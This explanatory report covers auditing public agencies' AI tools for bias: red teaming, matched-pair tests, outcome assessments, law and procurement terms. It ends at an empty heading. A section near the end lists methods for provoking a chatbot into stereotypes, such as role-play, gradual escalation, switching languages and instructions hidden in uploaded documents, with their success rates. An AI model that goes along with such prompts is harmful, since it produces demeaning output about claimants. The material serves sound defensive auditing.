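# Red teaming and outcome assessments as continuing audits for bias in public agencies' AI

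## Two kinds of bias and the tests that find them

Public agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for routine work such as selecting benefit claims and tax returns for review, summarising case notes and answering the public's questions. An AI tool is biased if it treats or affects some groups of people worse than others without good reason. Red teaming looks for bias by trying to make the tool produce it. Outcome assessment compares what happens to people in different groups after an agency uses the tool. An agency runs a continuing audit when it repeats its tests on a schedule and requires someone to act on the results.

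Two invented cases from a benefits office illustrate the two kinds of bias. In the first, a user spends twenty minutes baiting the office's eligibility chatbot with jokes and role-play, until it generates a reply calling all members of a certain ethnic group cheats. In the second, an AI tool summarises long case files for the officers who decide on home-care hours. It describes a man of 82 who cannot wash or dress alone as "unable to care for himself", but writes that a woman with the same difficulties "manages her daily routine with some support". The officer reads only the summaries, and awards him seven hours of help a week and her four.

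The chatbot's reply is overtly biased output, meaning that the text itself is demeaning, hateful or discriminatory. A screenshot is enough to prove it. The woman's four hours are a biased downstream outcome, meaning an unjustified difference in what groups receive or suffer after a use of the tool that looks harmless. Her summary is unobjectionable when read alone, so someone has to compare it with the man's to see the fault, and compare their hours to see the harm.

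*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) makes a similar distinction between first-order effects, such as toxicity or bias in a system's immediate output, and second-order effects, the long-term consequences of using it. The two distinctions differ slightly, because the mild wording in the woman's summary is a first-order effect even though a reader cannot spot it one summary at a time.

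### Why public agencies are a special case

A benefit claimant has one office to deal with, whereas a shopper insulted by a store's chatbot can shop elsewhere. Losing customers warns a business that something is wrong, but an agency gets no such warning because its caseload stays the same however badly its tool works. The agency hears from people who complain or appeal, and they are probably not typical of those the tool has harmed.

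The stakes are also high, because agencies decide whether people have money for rent and, in policing or immigration, whether they keep their liberty. Michigan used an automated system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefits, and 85% of its fraud determinations were wrong, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (2026). That figure covers only the people the system accused and does not show whether the errors fell more heavily on one group. The Federation classes MiDAS as a failure of basic function, and separately describes harm from systems that work as their owners intended. The summariser could belong in the second class, because it shortens files as the office asked.

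An agency also has legal duties, which vary by country, to give people reasons for its decisions and treat them equally. If an official cannot explain why a tool flagged a claim, the claimant has nothing specific to dispute.

### What each test can find

Bogen (2025) complained in *Assessing AI* that people use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably, and that the words risk losing their meaning. The differences matter because each test misses different problems.

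**Red teaming** is a deliberate attempt by people or software to make an AI system fail, here by producing biased output. The name comes from the war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and from American Cold War simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount how the US National Security Agency brought the practice into computer security in the 1980s, using teams to simulate attacks on classified systems.

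Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that most red-teaming exercises for systems that generate text follow four steps. The organiser gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, invites them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyses the evidence to fix the fault and test later models. The third step mostly consists of typing prompts or having software generate them. Singh and colleagues think this is too narrow, and want red teams to also examine the organisation that builds a system and the society where it is used.

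A red team would very likely get the benefits office's chatbot to produce an insult. It would not show how often the chatbot insults ordinary claimants, because the testers are trying to provoke it. It could also easily miss the summariser's bias, because no single summary looks like a failure. The choice of testers and methods also depends on the purpose of the exercise. Bogen points out that a search for unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers who can explore realistic scenarios freely, while a check on particular safeguards may need specialists and a fixed protocol.

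**A matched-pair test** gives the tool two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership and compares the results. The benefits office could take 300 old files, copy each one with the names and pronouns changed to the other sex, and run the summariser on both versions. One pair proves little, since a language model may word the same file differently on two runs. A consistent difference over hundreds of pairs is strong evidence that the names and pronouns are changing the output. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) applied this test to London care records and found that one model played down women's needs while another showed no gender difference.

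Because a matched-pair test changes only one detail, it can miss bias that works through other details in the file. Suppose women in the district more often have gaps in their work records, and a fraud-detection tool treats gaps as suspicious. Changing "Mr" to "Mrs" doesn't change the gaps, so the tool passes even though it flags far more women than men. The test also checks only the tool's output, and an officer who reads the whole file may still award the woman her seven hours.

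**An outcome assessment** compares what happens to people in different groups after an agency uses an AI tool, such as who gets a letter, whose payment stops, and how many hours each person receives. Because it measures results, it can detect the effects of the work-record problem and of causes that nobody thought to test for. But it can only be done after the tool has affected people, and it needs data on group membership, which agencies often lack. It also does not identify the cause of a difference. Women in the district might receive fewer hours because of the summariser, because officers already favoured men, or because more of the women live with a relative who helps.

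### Why a pass on one test does not carry over

The same model may run both a chatbot that refuses every slur and a summariser that plays down women's needs. A tool can pass a matched-pair test and still produce unequal outcomes because it uses work records or postcodes. Outcomes can also look equal when a tool is biased, because staff quietly correct its summaries. The bias then shows up in outcomes when the office gets busier and staff stop making corrections.

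Some direct evidence suggests that results do not transfer. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested seven models for bias linking gender to occupation. They compared standard bias tests, which use artificial prompts out of context, with three more realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, user personas and exercises for people learning English. The least biased model on the standard tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance. Seven models is a small sample, and none of the tasks resembles work on a benefits file. Still, an agency that accepts a provider's benchmark score as proof about its own summariser is assuming a connection that this study did not find. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (2023), a paper on extending bias benchmarks, argues that if a benchmark exposes no bias, the likely explanation is that the benchmark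 is limited.

The remedy is to use several methods together, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) did in a pilot evaluation with three levels. Model testing checks that a system can do what its maker claims, red teaming tries to induce risks, and field testing examines good and bad effects under regular use. Field testing is closely related to outcome assessment because it can show whom an interaction helped or harmed, and how often. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications, for scenarios that included planning meals and avoiding TV spoilers. The pilot is therefore evidence that one evaluator can run all three levels on the same applications, but it is not evidence about bias in decisions on benefits.

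Test results also go out of date. If the provider (the organisation that builds the system) replaces the underlying model, the deployer (the organisation that uses it, here the agency) is relying on a test of something it no longer runs. In a continuing audit, the agency therefore repeats a set of tests on a schedule and after changes, and someone must act on the results. Majumdar and colleagues observe that many organisations track basic technical measures but do not watch for bias that develops over time. They argue that red teaming becomes merely a performance without a process for turning findings into fixes.

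### Counting a tool's errors

Many agency tools sort people rather than write text, and outcome assessments of these tools depend on four counts. Suppose ten people, five women and five men, each claim a benefit. Three claims contain a serious error and seven are correct. The tool flags four people for investigation.

| | Claim has an error | Claim is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool flags the person** | 2 true positives | 2 false positives |
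| **Tool does not flag the person** | 1 false negative | 5 true negatives |

"Positive" means only that the tool flagged someone. A false positive here is an honest claimant who faces an investigation, and a false negative is a faulty claim that gets through. The tool's purpose determines which error hurts the person. If the tool searches for people who need home care, a false negative is someone who needs care but doesn't get it.

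The tool flagged two men, both with faulty claims, and two women, both with correct ones. An assessor who counted only flags would see that men and women were flagged equally often, but would miss that both people wrongly put under investigation were women.

With ten people, that could easily be luck. Four of the seven correct claims came from women, so a tool that picked its two false positives at random would pick two women two times in seven. Real assessments need far more people. They also need data on whether the claims the tool did not flag were correct, which agencies seldom check. Assessors can also turn the four counts into several fairness formulas, which can conflict.

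### Disparity and discrimination law

A disparity is any measured difference between groups, justified or not. Assessors mostly measure disparities between protected groups, whose members share a characteristic covered by discrimination law, such as race or sex. US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of such a characteristic, for example by setting a tool to add risk points for being foreign-born. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face burdens one group more than others without adequate justification. British and EU law make a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

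The leading American case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, describes how such a claim now proceeds. The worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing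 that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

Those questions are useful for auditing any tool, but their legal force in the United States is shrinking. The Constitution forbids only purposeful discrimination, as the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Title VI of the 1964 Act covers programmes that receive federal money. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court held that private people could not sue under the disparate-impact regulations that departments had written for Title VI, which left enforcement to the departments. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) deleted the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations, in line with an April executive order. The Education Department did the same in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), over the objection of 60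 civil rights and education groups that discrimination is not always explicit.

The argument for the retreat is that liability for effects pushes organisations to decide by race. The Office of Legal Counsel cites New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city could keep the results and risk a disparate-impact claim, or discard them because of the candidates' race. Under the office's opinion, employers would therefore have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. By October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had submitted its plan to withdraw the guidelines for White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC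 Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

An agency's matched-pair tests roughly correspond to disparate treatment, and its outcome assessments to disparate impact. The match is inexact because courts look for an agency's purpose, and a summariser has no purpose. Outcome data keep some legal value even under the Office of Legal Counsel's narrow reading, which treats a disproportionate effect as possible evidence of intent. The New Haven dilemma also limits the remedies, because an agency that responds to a disparity by simply setting a different threshold for each race may be committing disparate treatment.

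### Which test fits which stage

Majumdar and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and call for red teaming in each. An agency that buys a finished product is not involved in most of the early stages, so the table tracks a tool from the agency's point of view.

| Stage | Tests that fit | Data that exist by then |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase or design | Red teaming on paper: whom could the tool harm, and does the agency need it? Review of the provider's own tests | Provider's documents; past staff decisions; usually no output on the agency's own files |
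| Pre-launch test | Red teaming of anything that writes text; matched pairs on old or invented files; error counts on old cases | Output on test inputs; old cases with a settled result; nothing on how staff will use the output |
| Pilot | Matched pairs on current files; a first, small outcome assessment | Some real decisions, but few for each group; staff corrections; hardly any finished appeals |
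| Full use | Regular outcome assessments; checks on a random sample of people the tool did not flag; repeat red teaming | Decisions, payments, complaints and appeals; the truth mainly about people whom staff investigated |
| Update | The same red-team prompts and matched pairs on the old and new versions, then a fresh outcome assessment | Saved inputs and earlier results; no outcomes yet from the new version |
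| Retirement | A last outcome assessment; matched pairs on the successor | The fullest record of outcomes, if the agency has kept it |

The past staff decisions in the first row are easy to neglect. They supply the human baseline, which is the errors and disparities of the staff process that the tool replaces or assists. An agency that does not record them before launch may find them hard to reconstruct later. When the tool is retired, deciding whether to delete old logs is difficult because they are a privacy risk but also the only means of checking how the tool affected people who appeal late.

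## Setting the standard and securing access

Before the benefits office tests its summariser, it has to decide what result would count as a failure. Suppose its matched-pair test uses files recording that someone cannot wash alone, and the summaries mention this for 90% of the men and 80% of the women. The rules that bind the office determine whether anyone had to look for that ten-point gap and whether anyone must act on it. The office also needs a tester with no stake in the result, and a contract that gives the tester access to the summariser.

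### The federal rules on high-impact AI

US federal agencies take their instructions on AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their management. OMB's memorandum M-24-10, of March 2024, classed benefit decisions as "rights-impacting" uses of AI. For such uses, agencies had to test a tool in realistic conditions, find out whether it performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. They also had to consult affected groups and tell people when AI had influenced a decision against them.

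The Trump administration replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. OMB presumes that certain uses qualify, including fraud detection in government services and decisions on whether someone stays eligible for a benefit.

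Whether the summariser is high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". The officer decides the home-care hours but reads only the summary, and under M-25-21 a tool can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The office might still argue that the summariser only assists the officer's decision. If an agency decides that a tool in one of the presumed categories is not high-impact, an official must give the agency's chief AI officer written reasons, and the agency must publish a summary of them.

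The memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, so it does not cover a hand-made points score for suspected fraud, however many people the score harms. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply the rules where practicable.

For a high-impact tool, the agency must:

- test it before launch, in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use;
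- complete an impact assessment that compares the tool with the existing process, covers effects on civil rights, and sets a schedule for reassessment, including after significant modifications;
- monitor it after launch for adverse effects, including possible breaches of civil rights law;
- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must renew the waiver every year.

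None of this requires the agency to compare men with women. A conscientious agency would do so anyway, because it can hardly monitor for discrimination without comparing groups. A less conscientious one could check the summaries only as a whole, find that 85% mention the problem with washing, and call that a pass. M-24-10 ruled out relying on the overall figure alone.

M-25-21 requires agencies to plan for "unlawful discrimination", but what that covers depends on discrimination law, which is narrowing. The retreat from disparate impact under Title VI affects bodies that receive federal money, such as a state benefits office. The Constitution and narrower statutes on matters such as disability mainly govern a federal agency's own programmes. The summariser's gap would be easier to challenge than most disparities because it resembles disparate treatment. A fraud tool that flags more women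 because of gaps in their work records would be much harder to challenge.

### Two meanings of "unbiased"

A second memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, uses "unbiased" in a different sense. It carries out Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and applies to every large language model (LLM) that an agency buys, except in national security systems. It defines an unbiased model by two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A truth-seeking model answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. An ideologically neutral model does not slant answers towards a dogma, and its developers have not deliberately built in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

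OMB's example of a bias test is a set of paired prompts on political topics. A tester might ask the office's chatbot for the best case for raising benefits, then for the best case for cutting them, and compare the answers for length, tone and willingness to help. The method resembles the office's matched-pair test but checks for a different fault. A model could favour higher benefits in every answer and summarise men's and women's files identically. It could also be even-handed about welfare policy and still leave women's needs out of its summaries, so passing the political test is no evidence about the ten-point gap.

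The case for testing a model for ideology is that everyone pays for the government's chatbot and people of all political views have to use it. Officials also have political leanings, but theirs vary, while a single model gives every user the same slant. The executive order also argues that attempts to improve how models represent groups have made the models less truthful. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them.

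Group disparities are worth testing because they deprive people of money and care even when no sentence is slanted. They are also easier to check than political slant. Anyone with the summaries can recount the 90% and the 80%, while people of different politics will disagree about what counts as a neutral answer on welfare. People may also disagree about whether a disparity is justified, but they can start from the same numbers. For a tool that helps decide what individuals receive, it makes sense to put most of the testing effort into disparities and keep the political tests for chatbots that discuss policy.

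A federal agency may also be able to pursue the gap under M-26-04. A summary that omits a recorded inability to wash is less accurate, so the gap is partly a failure of truth-seeking. OMB notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and the same reasoning applies to summaries of case files. This argument would not apply to a fraud tool that reads work records correctly and flags more women as a result.

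The memorandum's requirements for evidence are much weaker. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (a summary of how the developer built and tested the product), user guidance, and a way to report bad output. They may also ask whether the vendor uses red teaming to look for bias, and may request the methods and results of its bias evaluations, but neither is required. A vendor could probably meet the minimum with documents it already publishes. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

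### How agencies have put the definition into contracts

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff, combines both meanings of bias. It repeats OMB's two principles but also defines algorithmic bias as systematic prejudice or unfairness in outcomes, and cites the government's duty to serve all citizens equitably. Its standard clause requires contractors to test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", share summary results with the department on request, and fix material bias at no extra cost. So M-26-04 does not prevent an agency from requiring tests for group disparities.

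The clause doesn't make clear who writes the tests, which it describes as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". It also omits the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, took longer to settle its wording. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to follow the two principles, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a forbidden dogma. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June draft dropped the example but required contractors to "ensure" compliance. The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA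 issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. The government may run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses.

That list names bias separately from ideological content, so an agency can test for group disparities. Critics worry about the ideological content item. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she supports evaluating models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, said the retreat from the earlier drafts showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and in contracts.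 The principles remain, since contractors must still supply related documents and testing methods on request.

States can choose their own standard. The law firm Pillsbury describes a California order on AI vendors that addresses civil rights, including protection against unlawful discrimination. A vendor that sells the same summariser to a federal agency and to California may therefore have to meet two different standards for bias.

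### Europe, Britain and Canada

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services. An agency must assess how such a tool will affect fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms they face, how people will oversee the tool, and what the agency will do if the harms occur. The agency must send the results to a national regulator. It must also monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the tool in decisions about them.

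The ten-point gap is the kind of harm such an assessment should anticipate, but the deployer can complete one on paper without running any files through the tool. The Act places most testing duties on the provider. It also has its own version of the "principal basis" problem, because it exempts some tools that only prepare material for a human assessment. A vendor might claim that exemption for a summariser, although tools that profile individuals don't qualify.

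The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. An agency should check the current text before relying on either date. Under the original Act, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for older tools that need no significant redesign.

Britain has no equivalent statute on AI, but its general equality law has proved demanding. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, including indirect discrimination. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this duty to the force's use of live facial recognition to scan crowds in Cardiff. The force had not checked whether the software made more mistakes for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had refused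 to reveal the make-up of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality.

The court found the refusal understandable but held that it did not excuse the force. The force had its own duty, which it could not delegate, to take reasonable steps to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was not unacceptably biased. Having an officer check each match before anyone acted on it did not meet that duty. The force lost this part of the case because it had not tried to find out whether the software was biased, though the court did not find that it was. A British benefits office that had never compared its summaries of men and women would be open to the same challenge.

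Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, is the most explicit of these rules about testing. It covers federal systems that assist or replace human judgment, including those built on hand-written rules, so both the summariser and the points score would fall under it. Before launch, a department must test the data and the model for unintended bias and complete a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside peer review. The department must then monitor outcomes on a schedule. If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to access and test it, which South Wales Police lacked.

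### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides duties between providers and deployers according to what each knows. Providers know how they built a model but not most of the uses customers will find for it, so they should disclose information such as whom they supply, and help researchers learn how development choices affect fairness. Deployers such as public agencies know their own use but very little about the model, so they should evaluate the system where people use it. The paper would not require either side to meet a fixed numerical target, such as selection rates for each group within 80% of one another, because what is fair depends on the use.

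This fits the summariser well. The provider has never seen the office's files and could not have predicted that washing would be the detail that went missing. The drawback is that if 400 offices use the same model, each has to run its own tests, and many have nobody who knows how. Raman and colleagues accept that providers may deserve more responsibility once researchers understand better how a model's faults carry over into its uses. Until then, a reasonable compromise is for the provider to run general tests and disclose the results, while the agency tests the model on its own task and files.

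Often a third company stands between the agency and the model's developer. For example, a software firm may rent the model, add its own instructions and sell the agency the summariser. OMB warns that what the agency can learn then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate through that firm. The firm's instructions can also introduce bias. An instruction to "keep it brief and positive", for instance, might remove more from some people's summaries than from others'. The Department of Energy's clause therefore requires such firms to disclose, on request, how they have modified a third party's model and how the changes should affect bias.

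### Who should do the testing

The vendor wants the sale and the agency's project team wants to launch on time, so both have a reason to hope that the tool passes. M-25-21 addresses this by requiring a reviewer from within the agency who did not help develop the tool. The reviewer's comments go into the impact assessment and to the official who signs to accept the risk. But the reviewer examines the assessment and does not have to run any tests, and the memorandum does not prevent the reviewer from reporting to the manager who wants the tool.

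In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note that internal auditors may have conflicts of interest, while external ones may not get the data they need. They propose a review by people outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system, with set interview questions for everyone from leaders to affected communities and a rubric for grading the work. They tried it on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance and a private firm's tool for tagging documents, and interviewed six experts. They report that the process was usable and found issues specific to each system. However, the researchers ran both trials themselves and call the evidence early, so the main argument for outside review is still that outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest.

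Hiring a firm doesn't remove those incentives, because the firm wants to be hired again. The benefits office could reduce the problem by fixing the fee in advance, barring the tester from selling repairs, and having the tester report to someone above the project's manager. If it can't afford a firm, it could swap testers with a neighbouring office. An insider who can see every log may well find more than an outsider with a demonstration account, so the office should settle access before seeking perfect independence.

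### What state contracts contain

Few American states seem to have settled the standard for bias audits or the access they require. For the Federation of American Scientists memo *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77% were standard boilerplate, such as who pays if someone sues. Transparency terms, such as audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3%, and cybersecurity terms 3.0%. Only 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability, including bias testing, which amounts to about 90 provisions, or fewer than one for every two contracts.

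The share of provisions is a rough measure, because every contract needs boilerplate and one well-written testing clause may be enough. The share of contracts with at least one such clause would be more informative. Still, 90 provisions can cover at most 90 of the 215 contracts, so more than half must have none.

Kim and Kesari write that neither the original contract for MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment fraud system, nor the $78 million agreement to replace it had meaningful terms on algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits. They argue that such terms could have revealed the system's errors before it falsely accused tens of thousands of people. They put its error rate at 93%, compared with 85% in the Federation's policy agenda. Their argument is plausible, but a clause only gives an agency the right to test, and Michigan would still have needed someone to run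 the tests.

Bad contract terms can also stay in force for years. In a separate set of more than 600 state contracts, the average length was seven years, and over four-fifths came through a cooperative scheme in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) draw on city employees' accounts of real purchases and conclude that existing reform efforts do not fully address the difficulties those employees face.

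### The terms an audit needs

The benefits office could start its negotiations from terms like these.

| Term | Wording the office could ask for |
|---|---|
| Logs | For every output, the vendor records the input, the output, the model version, the settings and the time. The office can export these records. |
| Version notice | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model or its settings, and keeps the old version running alongside the new one for that period. |
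| Test access | The office, or a tester it chooses, can run test files through the same version that staff use. Deliberate attempts to provoke bad output do not breach the terms of use. |
| Publication | The office can publish its methods and results after giving the vendor 14 days to point out security risks. |

The vendor's logs end with the summary, so the office has to record what the officer changed and how many hours the person received. It also has to decide how long to keep everything, because the EU's six-month minimum could run out before a slow appeal is over.

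Agencies need notice of changes because a provider can replace the model without altering anything that staff see. According to Will, GSA's clause gives contractors seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias. That trigger would be nearly useless for the summariser, since the vendor cannot know that a new version omits more of women's needs unless it has run the office's test. Any change of version is a better trigger, whatever effects the vendor expects. GSA's June draft came closer, with 30 days' notice of planned material changes. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy another part of the final clause, which pairs notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer.

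An agency can test a model without access to its code. Under M-25-21, an agency without that access should query the service and observe the output, or send test data to the vendor and get results back. Querying is better for a bias audit because a vendor that holds the 300 files can tune the product to pass on them, even unintentionally. The same memorandum advises agencies to check that vendors have not trained on the test data. GSA's June draft went further and let the government keep its benchmarks secret unless it relied on them to penalise a contractor, as Pullin and colleagues describe.

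Red teamers also need explicit permission, because providers' standard terms often forbid eliciting hateful text, and providers may suspend users who keep trying. Federal buyers have some protection because the GSA's AI contract clause overrides a vendor's terms of service where the two conflict, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. A city or state office has to negotiate its own exception.

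Vendors are likely to resist publication most. Some software licences have long barred customers from publishing benchmark results without permission, and Kim and Kesari report that an Idaho agency refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits, saying it was a vendor's trade secret. The office can offer to withhold code and security details, but it should not give up the right to publish error rates by group. Other offices may be using the same product under the same cooperative contract, and without the published rates they would have to discover the ten-point gap themselves.

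An office that has already signed a contract without these terms has the most leverage at renewal. Kim and Kesari propose shorter contracts and a rule of "no test, no renewal". They would also require vendors to complete a fact sheet with bias results for each protected group, and to update it whenever they retrain the model. San José, California, already requires vendors of high-risk tools to complete a fact sheet on topics such as training data and performance. Low-risk purchases there do not need a full review.

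## Red teaming for overtly biased output

Once its contract lets testers provoke the chatbot, the benefits office can find out what makes the chatbot insult people. A member of staff could probably provoke an insult in an afternoon, and the office should let one try because it costs almost nothing. To find out whether next year's version is better, though, the office needs a written rule, a record of every attempt and more than one person to judge the replies.

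### Writing the rule and choosing scenarios

A rule against "biased output" is too vague, because two people reading the same reply may disagree about whether it counts. The office could instead write that the chatbot must not state or imply that people are dishonest, lazy, stupid or dangerous because of the group they belong to. The rule should also forbid the chatbot from withholding help it is supposed to give. In its pilot evaluation, NIST counted a violation if an application either released prohibited content or withheld content it was supposed to give. The simplest way to stop a chatbot insulting Roma claimants is to make it refuse every question containing the word "Roma", but then claimants who mention that they are Roma get no help.

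Whoever writes the rule needs to know the local prejudices. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tested language models for cultural bias with experts from nine Asian countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the experts first met in online workshops to list the stereotypes they expected to find, starting from an American benchmark. The Indian experts added caste, which the benchmark lacks, and ranked it first. The Vietnamese experts reported that age prejudice in their country tends to target the young. A benefits office could hold a similar workshop with claimants' groups and front-line staff in a morning or two.

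The scenarios should come from real use of the service. Staff could take a few hundred questions from last month, remove the names, and look for situations where a social group is likely to come up. For example, a claimant might complain that the neighbours "get everything", or a landlord might ask whether to accept tenants on benefits.

IMDA told its testers to behave like ordinary users, not hackers. In one of its sample scenarios, a user hears that a new colleague may soon become pregnant and wants help telling the boss not to keep her. The chatbot could write something discriminatory even though this user isn't trying to break it. An agency also needs to test hostile attempts, because a hostile user is more likely to produce a screenshot that ends up in a newspaper.

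### Common types of attack

Most attempts fall into a few types. Testers ask the model to play a bigoted character, or set up a story in which someone gets humiliated. They ask for a neutral-sounding account of what society thinks of a group, or build a false claim about the group into a question and see whether the model corrects it. Some start with harmless requests and push a little further with each message. Others switch languages. If the chatbot accepts uploaded documents, a tester can hide instructions inside one.

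In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) counted how often some of these approaches worked. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korea's regional universities, which carry a stigma, to draw out stereotypes about people like themselves, mostly from ChatGPT. Role-play succeeded in 26 of 37 attempts (70%) and provocative scenarios in 9 of 11, but asking about society's views succeeded in only 7 of 16. These figures are rough, because some attempts combined several approaches and the testers rated their own results.

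IMDA reports that its testers often got stereotyped answers from flattering questions too, such as which group was the richest or prettiest. Asking about the poorest or ugliest group would have been a more obvious attempt to elicit bias.

### Recording and scoring the attempts

For every attempt, the office should keep the full conversation, the model version, the settings and the tester's reason for thinking the reply broke the rule. It needs the unsuccessful attempts, which testers naturally want to leave out, to calculate a success rate. It should also run each attempt several times. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that in a second challenge, on leaks of confidential data instead of bias, one application protected its data in one run and revealed it in another after an identical prompt.

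At least two people who did not write the attempts should then score the replies, without knowing which model produced them. The office also has to check that the scorers agree. The percentage of replies they agree on is misleading when violations are rare, because scorers can agree often by chance. For example, if two scorers read 200 replies, they might both mark the same 10 as insulting, each mark another 10 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 170. They would agree on 180 replies, or 90%. But two people who each marked a tenth of the replies at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9).

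Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that the scorers could have achieved beyond chance:

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call 0.44 "moderate", but that word overstates the agreement here. Of the 30 replies that at least one scorer marked, both marked only 10.

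Low agreement often means that the rule is unclear, so the scorers should discuss the disputed replies, rewrite the rule and score a new batch. Scorers' backgrounds can also cause disagreement. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. A panel of outsiders could therefore agree almost perfectly and still miss insults.

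Both governments' annotators had trouble with borderline cases. Among the labels NIST lists as uncalibrated, annotators could not tell in 111 of 741 cases (15%) whether an application had broken its rule. IMDA calls annotation the hardest part of its project, and some of its annotators wanted a sliding scale instead of a choice between "harmful" and "not harmful". In one disputed conversation, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner and the model suggested cities in Bihar. The tester flagged this as bias, but IMDA thought that penalising the model might be unfair, since many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

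### Attack success rate

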